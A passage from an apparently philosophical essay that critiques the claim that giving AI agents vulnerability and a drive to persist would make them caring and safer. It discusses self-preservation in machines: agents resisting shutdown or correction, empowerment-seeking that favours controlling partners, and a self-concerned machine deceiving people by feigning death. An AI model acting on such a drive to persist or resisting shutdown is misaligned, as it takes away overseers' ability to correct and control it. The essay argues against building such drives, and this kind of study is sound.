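3. Things wear out, so the agent drifts towards a terminal state unless it spends energy to prevent this.
4. To last, it therefore needs a drive to keep itself in working order.
5. Over long periods, it can best meet its future needs by keeping as much influence over the future as possible.
6. Other agents affect how much influence it will have.
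7. It therefore comes to protect them and care about them.

The influence in step 5 is empowerment, which the Self-Preserving Agent also tries to increase. A more general definition, which covers actions with uncertain results, is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about later states. In bits, it is

empowerment = uncertainty about the later state − uncertainty that remains once we know the action

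when the agent chooses among its actions in whatever way makes the difference largest. Suppose a robot has four buttons, and each is certain to turn on a different lamp. If it presses them equally often, we have log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about which lamp will come on. Knowing the button removes all of it.

| The robot | Uncertainty about the result | Uncertainty once we know the action | Empowerment |
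|---|---|---|---|
| Each button turns on its own lamp | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Every button turns on a lamp at random | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| The robot is dead | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A dead robot cannot influence anything, so an agent that maximises empowerment has reason to avoid dying. Lamps that switch at random give a robot as much variety as lamps that respond reliably to its actions, but it has no influence over the random ones. Empowerment depends on influence, so it differs from the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards variety.

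Danger alone doesn't produce the drive to persist in step 4. An ice sculpture can melt, but it does nothing to stay cold. Agents without the drive usually don't last, so something other than danger, such as evolution or a designer, has to supply it. Christov-Moore and colleagues point to biological evolution, and suggest that artificial evolution might have a similar result.

Step 5 also has exceptions. An adult barnacle stays cemented to a rock, which permanently limits its influence but stops the waves from carrying it off. Christov-Moore and colleagues allow for temporary losses of influence, such as sleep. They could add that the barnacle's strategy works only where conditions stay much the same.

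### Whether useful partners come to matter

The last step is the most doubtful. Suppose a robot can reach four rooms alone and eight when its partner opens a door. The partner is worth log₂ 8 − log₂ 4 = 1 bit to the robot, so the robot has a reason to keep its partner in good repair. That reason disappears once the robot learns to open the door itself. If the two must then compete for one charger, the robot may be better off without its partner.

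Empowerment may even favour controlling others over helping them. Suppose the partner can be in either of two rooms. If the partner moves freely, the robot's actions may carry no information about which room it is in. Keeping the partner on a lead lets the robot choose the room, which can add up to 1 bit to the robot's empowerment.

The experiments that Christov-Moore and colleagues cite don't remove this doubt. In one, a simulated agent opened a fence for its pet, but the agent was seeking variety, and it opened the fence partly because its designers had given weight to the pet's movements. A pet that wanders at random adds variety without adding to anyone's influence. In another, by Yoshida and Man, agents learned to help only when the designers had made a partner's needs part of an agent's own drive. This suggests that vulnerability wasn't enough to produce concern, but the last step assumes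 that it is.

Christov-Moore and colleagues expect long-lived agents to be wary of anything irreversible, whether smashing a glass jar or destroying another agent. An agent has some reason not to destroy another because it might need the other's help later. But if there is a 1 in 100 chance that it will need a stranger's help, and the help would be worth 1 bit, the stranger's survival is worth only 0.01 bits to it on average, which almost any small advantage could outweigh.

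They also suggest that an agent's self can expand to include reliable partners with whom it shares a future. A climber checks her partner's knot as carefully as her own, because if either fails they may both fall. An agent that depends on others for long enough might similarly stop distinguishing their needs from its own. People do often grow fond of colleagues they once merely needed, but they were already capable of fondness, and nothing in the definition of empowerment accounts for that capacity. Reliability is also a poor guide to whom people care about. A newborn baby is a very unreliable partner, yet its parents don't usually care less about it when it falls ill.

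Christov-Moore and colleagues could answer that the self expands through shared stress, in which one agent's distress upsets another's own balance. They list this as a way for concern about others to become intrinsic. Shared stress would probably work, but it is much the same as the coupling that Yoshida and Man had to add.

### Whether a stake makes machines safer

A machine that can die might be dangerous whether or not it cares about anyone. Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but they think powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. They also suggest that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share some of our priorities. They add that agents that depend on their environment to survive have a reason to look after it.

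The environment that suits a machine may not suit people. A robot with steel joints would last longer in dry air with no oxygen, because it wouldn't rust. An agent that avoids irreversible outcomes could also resist people's attempts to shut it down permanently, because that is about as irreversible as anything can be for the agent.

A drive to persist would give a machine more reasons to resist being shut down. A robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee has no reason to guard its off switch once it has delivered the coffee, or if another robot is sure to deliver it. A machine that valued its own existence would have a reason in both cases. In the off-switch game, a robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to leave the switch alone, but if it also valued its survival, it would have to weigh the two. When researchers clearly instructed language models to allow a shutdown, most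 of the models complied, so they probably don't have a strong drive to persist. It seems unwise to give them one without a good reason.

Some self-protection is useful. Man and Damasio ask whether an agent deserves to be called intelligent if it follows orders until it can no longer function. A rescue robot that destroys itself by walking into a fire can't carry out later rescues. But damage sensors and a suitable order of priorities could meet this need. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots had to protect themselves, but only when this didn't conflict with protecting and obeying people.

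Man and Damasio expected people to worry about robots that want to survive. According to Science News, they proposed two rules for robots, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy", and thought that an obligatory link between a robot's feelings and other people's would make it behave ethically. Empathy is a separate part of this design, and Yoshida and Man's results suggest that it must do more than give the robot information about others' feelings. If engineers learn to build the link, they could perhaps put it in a machine that has little interest in its own survival.

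Making a machine safe by keeping it dependent on people also conflicts with making it maintain itself. A robot that needs people to replace its parts has a reason to keep people around, but each repair it learns to do for itself weakens that reason.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, warn against powerful systems that try to preserve themselves. A system may do this as a means to some innocent-looking goal, or people may build it to do so, for profit or because they would like machines to replace humanity. They think even an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation could be a serious danger in an agent with superhuman abilities. They recommend precaution because a catastrophe could be irreversible and nobody knows how likely one is.

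Bengio and colleagues propose an alternative called "Scientist AI", a system that explains observations and estimates probabilities but doesn't pursue goals in the world. It could estimate how likely another system's plan is to cause harm, and block the plan if the risk were too high. Christov-Moore and colleagues compare agents that have a stake in the world with agents that don't, but we might need neither kind of agent if a system without goals could do most of the useful work. Bengio and colleagues haven't shown that it could do all of that work. Christov-Moore and colleagues are particularly interested in robots for caring relationships, and a robot has to act in the world to look after patients.

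### Harming what we build

If one of these proposals succeeded, its designers would have made something they could harm. An owner might wrong such a robot by neglecting it or scrapping it for a newer model, which is not possible with a Roomba.

Training could make this worse, because agents often learn to stay alive by dying many times. Each training run in the simplest of Yoshida and Man's experiments lasted 25,000 steps. A partner that never got food would starve about every 15 steps, or more than 1,600 times in a run. Few people would say these partners suffered, but if dying mattered to the agents, using the same method on them would be appalling.

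Parents also create beings who will suffer and die, and we don't usually blame them for it, but they don't make their children vulnerable in order to get better work out of them. Breeding working dogs might be a closer comparison. Many people accept it as long as the owners treat the dogs well, and they would presumably expect owners of mortal machines to take on similar duties.

A machine could have self-concern without being conscious, and Sims asks whether we would then have a duty not to interfere with its efforts to keep going. If we can wrong only beings that feel, we would have no such duty. Man and Damasio say that their robots might benefit from merely "acting as if they have feeling", so builders who wanted the benefits without the duties might prefer robots of that kind. But the builders might not be able to tell whether a robot felt or only acted as if it did. Sims adds that a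 self-concerned machine might deceive people, as some animals do by feigning death, so its behaviour might not show which it was.

### If the constitutive claim is false

Several of these conclusions don't depend on the claim that caring requires self-maintenance. Skins that detect damage would be useful either way, and a machine with a drive to persist might resist shutdown even if it cared about nothing. Christov-Moore and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on the claim either, because they say only that vulnerability is one possible source of care.

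But if caring does not require self-maintenance, people who want caring machines may not need to make them mortal. A robot might care about its patients while relying on the hospital for all its maintenance. It would have a stake in what happened to people but not in its own survival, so the danger of agents with no stake in the world would not by itself be a reason to build machines that can die. The moral objection to building such machines would also be stronger, because designers would be exposing them to harm when there might be another way to make them care.

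If caring requires self-maintenance, engineers who want a caring machine have to accept at least some of these risks. They still might not succeed, since caring may require other things too. Anyone who wanted to avoid making machines that care could do so by making sure that people continued to maintain them.
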